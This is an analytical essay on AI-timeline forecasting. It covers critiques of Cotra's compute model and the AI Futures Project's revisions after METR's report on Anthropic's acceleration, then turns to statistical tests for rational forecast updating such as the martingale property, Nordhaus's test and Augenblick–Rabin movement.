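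The model's range was also too narrow, with less than a 10% chance of AI arriving by forecasters' current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated important inputs, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency, as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given even a 20% chance to tenfold yearly growth, her forecast would have kept a substantial probability for the early 2030s, which later evidence could have raised gradually.

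There are two reasons for caution about Alexander's verdict that the method was sound and one input was wrong. First, he is a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of short timelines. Second, transformative AI has not arrived, so we don't yet know whether a trillionfold increase is the right distance, even though we know Cotra's growth rate was wrong. The corrected model's 2030 matches what many forecasters expected when he wrote, but they had been watching the same trends in computing power, so their forecasts are not fully independent evidence for it.

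### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, criticized the report in 2021. He distrusted the anchors and thought the whole calculation would become irrelevant. Nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more on the methods of the day, but by 1920 people knew how. He expected a similar change of method in AI, too large to count as "algorithmic progress". If the existing approach wouldn't work until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find another one before then.

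The last step is sound even if one rejects the others. Suppose the existing approach has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, and another approach has an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. A forecast that models only one route to the milestone will be too late on average, because other routes can make the date earlier but not later.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the new method he predicted has not appeared, and progress came mostly from the growth in effective computing power that Cotra had tried to measure. Alexander considers the reasoning models of 2024 as a counterexample but judges them too small a break to count. That is debatable, because Yudkowsky hadn't said in advance how large a change would have to be, so his supporters and critics can disagree over whether reasoning models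 are a hit or ordinary progress.

The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to finding the actual fault. He argued that an elaborate model could depend almost entirely on one or two inputs. He mainly doubted Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, which held up well enough. But he also noted in passing that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

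### AI 2027 and the delay in the newspapers

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates more often than Cotra and has also changed the milestone it reports. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). All dates are medians except those for November 2026, when the group said SAR would likely arrive during 2027.

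| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI 2028 | AGI 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI December 2030, AC late 2029 | AGI January 2035, AC early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC mid 2028 | AC mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | AC November 2027 | AC January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR 2027 | SAR 2027 |

The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a new forecasting model, with later dates, in December. Newspapers reported the change as a long delay. Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian article, that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. 一色 (2026) told Japanese readers in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the date had slipped by about four years, to May 2031.

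Those comparisons set the most likely year in one forecast against a different kind of number in the next. The new model produced the 2031 date when every input was set to Lifland's median estimate. The project's website showed that result by default, and several newspapers took it for Kokotajlo's view, but his median for AC was late 2029. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, and by January 2026 his median for AC was early 2032, a delay of between one and two years. The true delay was slightly longer, because AC is an easier milestone and should arrive sooner.

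Antena 3's article correctly reported that 2027 had been the "most likely" estimate, although its headline was about the end being postponed. It also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that his timeline had already been longer than 2027 at publication and was now a bit longer still.

Slower progress caused only part of the real delay. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and in August 2025 he moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland attributes his own later dates to corrections to the group's previous model, evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and early results from the new model. 一色's explanation was instead that the new model allowed for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

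### April 2026

In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered his threshold for AC from three working years to one. Opus 4.6 contributed to both changes, and if he based both on the same fact about the model, he counted that fact twice.

A simplified calculation shows how much each change mattered, assuming that the best model had a task time horizon of one hour at 80% success and that growth is exponential.

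| Doubling time | Months to a three-year threshold | Months to a one-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 | 60 |
| 4 months | 50 | 44 |

In the simplified version, shortening the doubling time and lowering the threshold together bring AC forward by 25 months. The shorter doubling time would account for 19 of those months by itself, and the lower threshold then adds another six. In Kokotajlo's own model, growth speeds up, so its dates are earlier than the simplified version's.

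Opus 4.6 could justify both changes if Kokotajlo learned two different things from it. If the model was more useful in practice than he expected from one with a 12-hour time horizon, he had good reason to lower the threshold. If it impressed him because it could do such long tasks, the measured time horizon already reflected that.

The possible overcount is fairly small. At Kokotajlo's old doubling time, the next model after Opus 4.5 should have reached about 7 hours at 50% success. METR measured 12 hours, 1.7 times as much. If using Opus 4.6 convinced him that AC was three times closer than he had thought, the threshold should have fallen only by a factor of about 1.8, from three years to about 20 months, because the measurement already accounts for the other factor of 1.7. Cutting it to one year instead would bring AC forward by an extra three months, out of a total revision of about a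 year and a half.

The doubling time is a larger problem. All the reasons the AI Futures Project gave for lowering it come from METR's series, and METR's change of test tasks could alone explain most of the difference between Kokotajlo's old estimate and his new one. To that extent, he was correcting an old measurement rather than responding to evidence that AI had sped up.

The update did use some evidence from outside METR's tests. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that automated AI research was close. The group gave these predictions only a little weight, explaining that it would have had good reason to doubt AC by 2029 if nobody at the companies had expected it. That reasoning is correct, but the researchers had been predicting the same thing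 for some time, so hearing it again shouldn't move a forecast much.

### Three methods that agreed

In August, Lifland and colleagues stopped relying on task time horizons alone, because it wasn't clear which horizon, if any, would correspond to AC, and people disagreed about how much growth would accelerate. They added the coding-uplift method described earlier and a method based on revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they extrapolated revenue to the level they guessed a company would have when it reached AC. They also allowed for slower growth, at five- to sevenfold a year.

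The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he became slightly more confident. He stressed that he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. That reduces the risk that he steered the methods towards the same answer, but it doesn't make them independent. All three used the same model of AI progress and the same assumptions about future computing power, and he chose the inputs for all of them. The measures also overlap, because AI that does longer coding tasks speeds up engineers, and companies pay for it. The group admitted that it might have chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his numbers.

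Suppose each method's date has a typical error of σ months, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + 2ρ)/3).

If σ is 12 months and the errors are unrelated, averaging the three methods reduces the error to 7 months. If ρ is 0.7, the error falls only to 11 months, so the second and third methods add very little.

Close agreement can be a warning, because three dates are more likely to fall close together when the methods share their mistakes. Two such methods would typically differ by about 17 months if their errors were unrelated, but by about 9 months if their errors had a correlation of 0.7.

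Lifland treated the model differently. In 2025, the group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate, and he again set his dates later than the model's, though by less. Three months later, he forecast SAR, a more advanced milestone, for 2027. An allowance for unknown mistakes should usually widen a forecast on both sides, but his mainly moved it later.

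Kokotajlo's median for AC moved forward by seven or eight months between April and August. The group said its timelines had changed little and its methods had improved a lot, which suggests that new methods, rather than faster progress, explain most of the shift. The August forecasts were also newly conditioned on no deliberate slowdown. This probably had a small effect, since some of the forecasters had already been assuming it, but nobody published the August dates without that condition.

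### Grading reality against a scenario

Kokotajlo could also check his August forecast against *AI 2027*, which describes events month by month, by comparing the pace of actual events with the scenario's. For example, if revenue in August 2026, sixteen months after publication, matched the scenario's figure for twelve months after publication, actual revenue growth would be running at 75% of the scenario's pace.

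If a milestone comes M months after publication in the scenario, and reality moves at a fraction p of the scenario's pace, the milestone actually arrives M/p months after publication. Lifland and colleagues estimated a pace of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They calculated that 75% would put AC in mid 2027, and Kokotajlo thought 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates imply an M of about 20 months. With that M, AC would arrive in August 2027 at a pace of 70% and in February 2027 at 90%. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of this check.

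An advantage of this method is that the forecasters wrote down their expectations before the events. But a detailed scenario can be wrong in ways that a single trend can't. For example, the group had correctly expected coding automation to dominate early 2026, but had also expected China to merge its AI companies into a national project by the middle of the year, which had not happened.

The measures behind the average pace varied widely, though. In the grading that produced a pace of 65%, AI companies' revenue was at 80% of what the scenario had predicted, while the speed-up of software research from AI was at 17%. Data-centre construction and benchmark scores raised the average. The research speed-up is the measure most closely connected to AC, so it arguably deserved more weight. The group replied that it had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began,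 which made this measure look worse. Revenue later moved ahead of the scenario's prediction.

By August the group had also dropped the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid 2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025, and had made separate estimates for the effects of public and internal AI systems. Some of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may therefore come from the change in measures. The worst miss was on public attention to AI, where the chosen survey showed no progress, and the group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. Perhaps it should have, but replacing only the measures that went badly will always make a forecast look closer to schedule.

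A more basic difficulty is that large data centres, fast-growing revenue and rising benchmark scores would be likely in 2026 whether AC was going to arrive in 2027 or in 2035, so matching the scenario's early chapters is weak evidence for the later ones. The date also depends on reality continuing to move at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. In *AI 2027*, AI research accelerates sharply in 2027 as AI takes over more of the work, and sixteen months of ordinary growth could not test that.

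### METR's report on Anthropic

METR reported evidence about that acceleration on 5 November 2026, after investigating Anthropic. Four METR researchers had worked with the company for eleven weeks. Zvi quotes much of the report and lists what the researchers could examine, including test scores for unreleased models, data on training and algorithms, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

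METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less precise than that interval, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that benchmark progress in one year had matched that of the previous two.

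METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes this share as very uncertain and reports that METR treated the staff polls reporting twelvefold gains as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work is different from speeding up a company.

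Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. A technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi explains that someone could still argue from the public results for a single jump with the Mythos model and no change in the growth rate. Neither Epoch AI's index nor OpenAI's internal version of it shows a doubling across the wider industry. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or the others may not yet have counted their newest models.

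A single jump could explain part of the measured acceleration. The three months' lead that Wiblin credited to Mythos would make a year of normal progress look 1.25 times as fast, even though the growth rate hadn't changed. That would leave most of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration unexplained, but it would lower the rate a forecaster should project into next year.

METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement, and that the comparison period might have been unusually slow. It added that its estimate could be too low for the future if more research is automated. It found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of these obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

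Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company redacted a lot and that this makes the work harder to check. He defends the decision, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

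The redactions don't show which way the missing evidence points. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have welcomed a report of fast progress. But it had also been accused of racing ahead while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, so it might have preferred a lower figure. METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted material, and it criticised the company in public. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR accepts no payment for this work but relies on companies for access, and Mother Jones reports that this reliance has led critics to doubt that it can hold Anthropic to account. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another.

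### From the report to a 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days later and warned that, in its hurry, it might have made modelling errors. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. An overall rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, for a rate of 1.7. METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 give a range of about 1.2 to 2.6.

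A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a much larger effect than engineers working 1.7 times as fast, because research also depends on experiments, which need computing power that faster engineers don't supply. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4%.

The group then forecast SAR in several ways. "Research taste" in the table is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

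| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson of AI improving itself | 2027 |
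| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Nearly every method in the table depends on data from Anthropic, so the table is weaker confirmation than it looks. If the company's staff exaggerate their gains, or if its index overstates real improvement, several of these dates will all be too early. Davidson's model avoids some of this problem, but it assumes that AI research can keep speeding itself up without more hardware, which is one of the main points in dispute. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

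The February date needs the most care because the group kept only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7, which come from the most extreme few per cent of its model's futures. Such futures tend to combine several aggressive assumptions, including unusually rapid growth. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, it ruled out many of the steepest paths, and the predicted date moved later.

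Filtering also treats the estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the speed-up is centred on 1.25 with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and METR's estimate has a typical error of 0.35. The chance of an estimate of 1.7 or more was then about 15%, so an estimate that high is less surprising than a true speed-up that high. Bayes' rule gives a revised estimate of about 1.4, roughly a third of the way from the old belief to the new measurement.

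That would be the right answer for someone who fully trusted the old model, which the group did not. If a forecaster had given a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and such a report was 50% likely if it was, the report would raise that chance to about 45%. A sensible estimate then lies between 1.4 and 1.7. Simulations from the old model, filtered or not, also deserve less weight than before. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

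The simpler methods are more persuasive because they don't assume that the feedback will strengthen. Extending the recent pace in a straight line still gives SAR by the end of 2027. Most of the revision therefore depends on whether Anthropic's pace of progress really doubled and whether it will stay at the new rate, which is the regime-change problem again. If the true factor is closer to 1.3, or if a one-off jump explains much of the increase, the straight line gives a later date.

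In November, the group also calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nineteen months after the scenario's publication, the speed-up had reached a level that the scenario reaches after 24 months, a pace of 126%. In August, the group had graded reality as 10% to 30% slower than the scenario. But that grade averaged many measures, while the November comparison used only one, so the difference doesn't mean that reality moved from well behind the scenario to well ahead of it in three months.

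Zvi agreed with the direction of the revision and thought it overdue. He asked what people had expected METR to find, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been saying their research was speeding up. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had already put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. The Opus and Haiku documents and METR's report all draw on Anthropic's own index, so the figures of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are successive readings of one series. A forecaster who had responded to the earlier readings should have moved much less in November. The change since August therefore overstates what the METR report contributed. METR mainly added the unreleased models, an outside check on Anthropic's claims and the estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI.

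He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. The group's forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the group published it alongside an appeal for one. If AI companies or governments respond to such appeals and SAR arrives well after 2027, the delay would not by itself show that the group misjudged the technology.

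McCandlish said Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of its pace. If that analysis includes dated scores for the unreleased models, outsiders can fit the growth rate with and without the jump at Mythos.

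## Checking a history of revisions for predictability

When Zvi asked what people had expected METR to find at Anthropic, he was appealing to the martingale property: a rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If forecasters expect the next report to make them more confident on average, they already have reason to be more confident and should raise their probability now.

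The rule follows from adding up cases. Suppose a coming report can have several results. Call the chance of the first result q₁ and the probability the forecaster would give the milestone after seeing it p₁, and so on for the others. Then q₁ × p₁ is the chance that the report has the first result and the milestone arrives. Exactly one result will occur, so adding these products gives the total chance of the milestone, which is the forecaster's present probability:

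p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

A forecaster can follow the rule and still predict the direction of their next revision, as long as the average expected change is zero. For example, a forecaster might give AC a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They think there is a 30% chance that METR's next report will show faster progress, which would raise their probability to 68%. Otherwise it will fall to 28%. The unlikely rise of 28 points offsets the likely fall of 12, so the average is still 40% (0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.28). The forecast is therefore consistent, even though the forecaster is 70% confident that the next revision will be downward.

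### How far a probability is likely to rise

The martingale property also limits the chance of a large upward revision. Suppose the present probability is p, and q is the chance that it will later be at least k times as high. Those cases add at least q × kp to the average of the later probabilities, and the remaining cases can't add less than zero. Since the average is p, q can be at most 1/k. The same limit applies to the chance of ever reaching kp, even briefly, because the average would still be p if the forecaster stopped revising the first time the probability got that high.

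Someone who gives a milestone a 5% chance should therefore think it at most 10% likely that they will ever give it 50%. The limit also applies to falling estimates. Someone at 90% gives failure a 10% chance, so they should think it at most 20% likely that they will ever drop to 50%.

Cotra's 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the date that later became forecasters' median. Someone who accepted the model in 2020 and later adopted that median raised their probability for that date from under 10% to 50%. By the model's numbers, the chance of an increase that large was at most one in five. This is weak evidence for Hobbhahn's complaint that the model was overconfident, since one-in-five events are fairly common.

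Repeated swings are harder to justify. A forecaster whose estimate is 20% can expect it to ever reach 30% with a probability of at most two thirds, and from there to ever return to 20% with a probability of at most seven eighths. The chance of the round trip is therefore at most about 58%, and the chance of ten round trips is under half a percent.

### Carlsmith on expecting to be more worried

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies risks from advanced AI, wrote in a 2023 essay that he and many other people had become more worried about an AI catastrophe after trying new models such as GPT-4. That makes sense for anyone who had expected a worse model, but Carlsmith had expected fast improvement and his worry rose anyway.

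He explains that he had accepted the forecast intellectually without quite believing it. A friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Months later, researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town, and the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. He then began to take more seriously the idea that people might be living in a simulation too. He had already been nearly sure that someone would build such a simulation, so seeing it should have changed his view very little.

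He found the same mistake in his own published numbers. In 2021 he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build AI advanced enough to cause one at 65%. Together these imply that once such AI existed, he would put the danger at only about 8%. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that figure implies. Soon after publishing the 5% estimate he more than doubled it, a change he should have considered less than 50% likely beforehand.

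Carlsmith describes how such an inconsistency could cost money. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe will be 20% if GPT-6 turns out to be frighteningly capable. A ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens would then be worth $20 to them, so they agree to sell one for $30 in that case. GPT-6 arrives and is frighteningly capable, but they now think the chance is 50%. They have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50, although nothing about GPT-6 has surprised them.

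The same check works for timelines, and a forecaster can do it before any evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives AC a 20% chance by the end of 2028, is 80% sure that next year's best model will be on trend, and suspects they would raise their forecast to 35% after using such a model. Even if they would drop to zero otherwise, their expected later forecast is 28%. They should either raise the forecast to at least 28% now or decide that 35% would be an overreaction. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for known biases. For example, someone afraid of flying shouldn't adopt in advance the risk estimate they will make on the plane.

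Carlsmith also points out that a good Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. He thinks people should generally expect later evidence to move them towards what they already believe. A forecaster who gives AC a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 should see an 80% chance that this figure will end at zero, so if it keeps rising, they should suspect that it started too low.

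There are exceptions, and Carlsmith got one of them from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A boat is going down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is now 8%. They should expect that risk to rise when no sign appears, but only to 10%, and they will probably survive. A passenger who sees no sign and raises the estimate to 50% must have misjudged the risk from waterfalls, either at the start or now.

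Carlsmith warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. The earlier estimate may have been wrong, and people who name a probability rarely have a full set of expectations about their future opinions. He thinks it is better to say "oops" and adopt the better number.

### Nordhaus's test for correlated revisions

Carlsmith's check requires knowing what a forecaster expected in advance, but an outsider usually has just a list of past forecasts. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, derived a test that uses only such a list.

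The test uses repeated forecasts of one fixed event, such as economic growth in a particular year. Call the revision at time t rₜ. If the forecaster is using all available information, the expected next revision is zero whatever they know at time t, and one of the things they know is rₜ. Successive revisions should therefore be uncorrelated. In the equation

rₜ₊₁ = a + λrₜ + error,

both a and λ should be zero.

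Suppose news justifies raising a forecast by 10 points, but the forecaster raises it by 5, then by 2.5, then by 1.25. Each revision is half the previous one, so λ is 0.5. A forecaster who raises it by 15 and later lowers it by 5 produces a negative λ. A positive λ is therefore a sign of sluggishness, and a negative λ of overreaction.

All the forecasts in the history have to be about the same event. As Nordhaus (1985) pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, most studies of forecasting had used a series of forecasts about different events, such as each year's prediction for the following year. The chance of AGI by 2035 meets this requirement because the date is fixed, but the chance of AGI "within ten years" has a later deadline each time someone answers.

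Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, whereas chance alone would make it positive in about half. The tests probably weren't independent, since one oil shock affects many forecasts, but the result is still very lopsided. Nordhaus and Durlauf's *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus. The forecasters seemed averse to large, rapid changes. The solar projections had a similar fault.

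One event gives only a handful of revisions, too few for a reliable correlation, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling revisions across events. Pooling also helps with selection bias. People tend to examine a forecast's history after a dramatic event, and when an unlikely event occurs, even a perfect forecaster's revisions will mostly have gone up. In the earlier example of two growth rates, the sceptic followed Bayes' rule exactly and still revised upward five times in a row, because the example assumed that the fast trend was right. A fair test must also include the nine cases out of ten where the sceptic expected the slow trend to be right, since most revisions in those cases would have gone down.

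### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much forecasters change their minds with how much they learn. It measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

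In the proof, p is today's probability and p′ is tomorrow's. The expected squared change is the average of p′² − 2pp′ + p². Because the average of p′ is p, this simplifies to the average of p′² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of p′ − p′², which simplifies to the same expression. The two are equal at every step, so their totals are equal. If a question resolves, its final uncertainty is zero, so expected movement over its whole history equals the starting value of p(1 − p).

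A forecast that starts at 10% has a starting uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The table gives the movement for several ways the forecast could end.

| Path from 10% | Movement |
|---|---|
| To 100% in steps of 10 points | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 |
| To 100% in steps of 5 points | 18 × 0.0025 = 0.045 |
| To 100% in one jump | 0.81 |
| To 0% in one step | 0.01 |

If all the evidence arrives at once, one in ten forecasts of 10% will jump to 100% and the other nine will drop to zero. The jump to 100% is nine times the expected movement, measured as the squared change in probability. But the average movement across all ten forecasts is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals the expected movement.

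The rise in steps of 5 points has half the expected movement. An average that low across many of a forecaster's questions would indicate that they update too slowly, but a single smooth rise can be rational, like the one-way run of revisions described earlier. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, so if he wins, the forecast will have climbed to 100% in tiny steps. The forecast makes large moves only in the histories where he loses.

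Movement in a single history is suspicious only when it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of movement above 2.69. Reaching that level would take about 270 revisions of ten points each, although they think the true limit is about half as high. Greenblatt's changes from 25% to 15% and back to 26% add up to a movement of only 0.022. His uncertainty rose slightly over the same period, so his movement exceeded his reduction in uncertainty, but by far too little to show a fault in his forecasting.

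Thomas Kwa uses the same arithmetic in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* to calculate that a forecaster who starts at 50% and always moves by one point will need 2,500 revisions on average to reach certainty, or 25 with steps of ten points. A commenter replied that this assumes a steady flow of evidence. If a 50% risk is spread evenly over ten years and nothing gives advance warning, the probability changes by about a tenth of a point in a typical week until the event happens. The two later agreed that either pattern can be rational, so you can't tell much about the quality of someone's revisions by counting them.

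Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three large sets of forecasts. The ratio in the table is movement divided by the fall in uncertainty, and it would average 1 for a rational forecaster.

| Source of probabilities | Events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People forecasting world events | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a baseball statistics site | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 | 1.046 |

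The 3,408 people took part in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues also studied. Their forecasts moved 20% more than what they learned justified. The excess was partly a personal habit, because people who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half (the correlation was 0.71 among people who made an above-average number of forecasts). Random slips in entering probabilities could also produce excess movement, but to explain this much they would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%.

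Betfair's small excess came mostly from tiny bets, and without them the ratio was 1.012. Fangraphs calculates a team's chance of winning from the results of past games in similar situations, and its probabilities moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the sport may have changed since those games, or that the algorithm uses some information and then drops it.

They also point out that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good result on this test. Calibration compares each probability with the outcome and doesn't measure how the probabilities change over time. If a forecaster bases each probability only on the latest piece of evidence and forgets everything before it, events they give 70% may well happen 70% of the time, but their forecast will swing back and forth without ever becoming more certain.

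Nordhaus found too little movement, while Augenblick and Rabin found too much. The kind of evidence people faced may partly explain the difference, since Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones. Averaging also matters, since Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus forecast underreacts.

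A group can be slower to update than its members because each of them knows something different. Suppose ten forecasters each learn a different fact that justifies raising the forecast by two points. Each does so, and the group's median rises by two points. As the facts spread, everyone's forecast rises by another 18. The median's revisions are then predictable, even though every forecaster used all the information they had. This matters for AI timelines because the longest public series are group medians.

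### Why a median date can drift predictably

Those series also report dates. The martingale property applies to probabilities and averages, including the average arrival date if there is one, but not to medians. In the simplest case, the known, constant yearly chance discussed earlier, the median moves one year later for every year that passes without the milestone.

A median can also be expected to move in a predictable direction when evidence is about to arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a fast path that reaches the milestone in 2028 and a 40% chance to a slow path that reaches it in 2045. The median is 2028. Next month, a study will show which path is right. There is a 60% chance that the median will stay at 2028 and a 40% chance that it will jump to 2045, so its expected value after the study is nearly 2035. A second forecaster who gives the fast path a 40% chance starts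 with a median of 2045 and should expect it to move about seven years earlier. Both forecasters are consistent, because the expected change in each one's probability of arrival by 2030 is zero.

Even the average date is hard to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster facing the right kind of evidence. Moving an average date back and forth by ten years would be strange for a forecaster who was sure of the date to within two years, but not for one whose forecast spanned a century. Testing a timeline therefore requires the probability that the technology will arrive by a fixed date, because probabilities, unlike dates, have a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

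### The Metaculus dates

Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus, a website that combines them into a community prediction. In January 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked Metaculus users when a single system would be able to do a set of tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives two examples: solving SAT maths problems from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

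The table gives the community's median date. The first three entries come from The Decoder, the next three from copies of the question page, and the last from Metaculus's list of AGI questions. For most rows, the date on which the community held the forecast is approximate.

| Date of forecast | Median date | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years |
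| Early 2023 | January 2026 | 3 years |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years 8 months |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2 years 1 month |

Timelines in this series shrank only until 2023, and not steadily, though people usually cite it as an example of shrinking timelines. The community's dates drifted later during 2021 and then moved sharply earlier in 2022. One reader who fitted a line to the forecasts from 2022 onwards found the date approaching by 16 years per year, which implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. Since early 2023 the median has moved more than two and a half years later.

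Nordhaus's test, applied roughly to the table, shows no clear pattern. Of the five pairs of successive revisions, two go in the same direction and three in opposite directions. Even a clear pattern would prove little with only six revisions of a median.

Much of the movement since 2025 looks smaller when expressed as the probability of arrival by a fixed date. The February 2025 copy of the Metaculus forecast has a median of 21 October 2027. By July, the median had moved more than five months earlier, but interpolating between the quartiles gives about a 54% chance of arrival by that October date, up from 50%. By the end of October 2025 the median was back where it had been, so the community's probability had risen about four points and then fallen by the same amount.

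The later date in July 2026 is also less pessimistic than it looks. In July 2025, the community put about 36% of its probability before late July 2026, but the milestone didn't arrive by then. Removing the lapsed probability and scaling up the rest puts the new median at the old 68th percentile, in the first half of 2029. The actual median was several months earlier, in August 2028, so the community may have seen evidence of faster progress even though its date moved later. Alternatively, some users may never have removed their lapsed probability, which would make the median too early. The 2025 copies still showed a 0.1% or 0.2% chance that the milestone had arrived before the end of March 2020, although that could be a side effect of how the site draws its curves.

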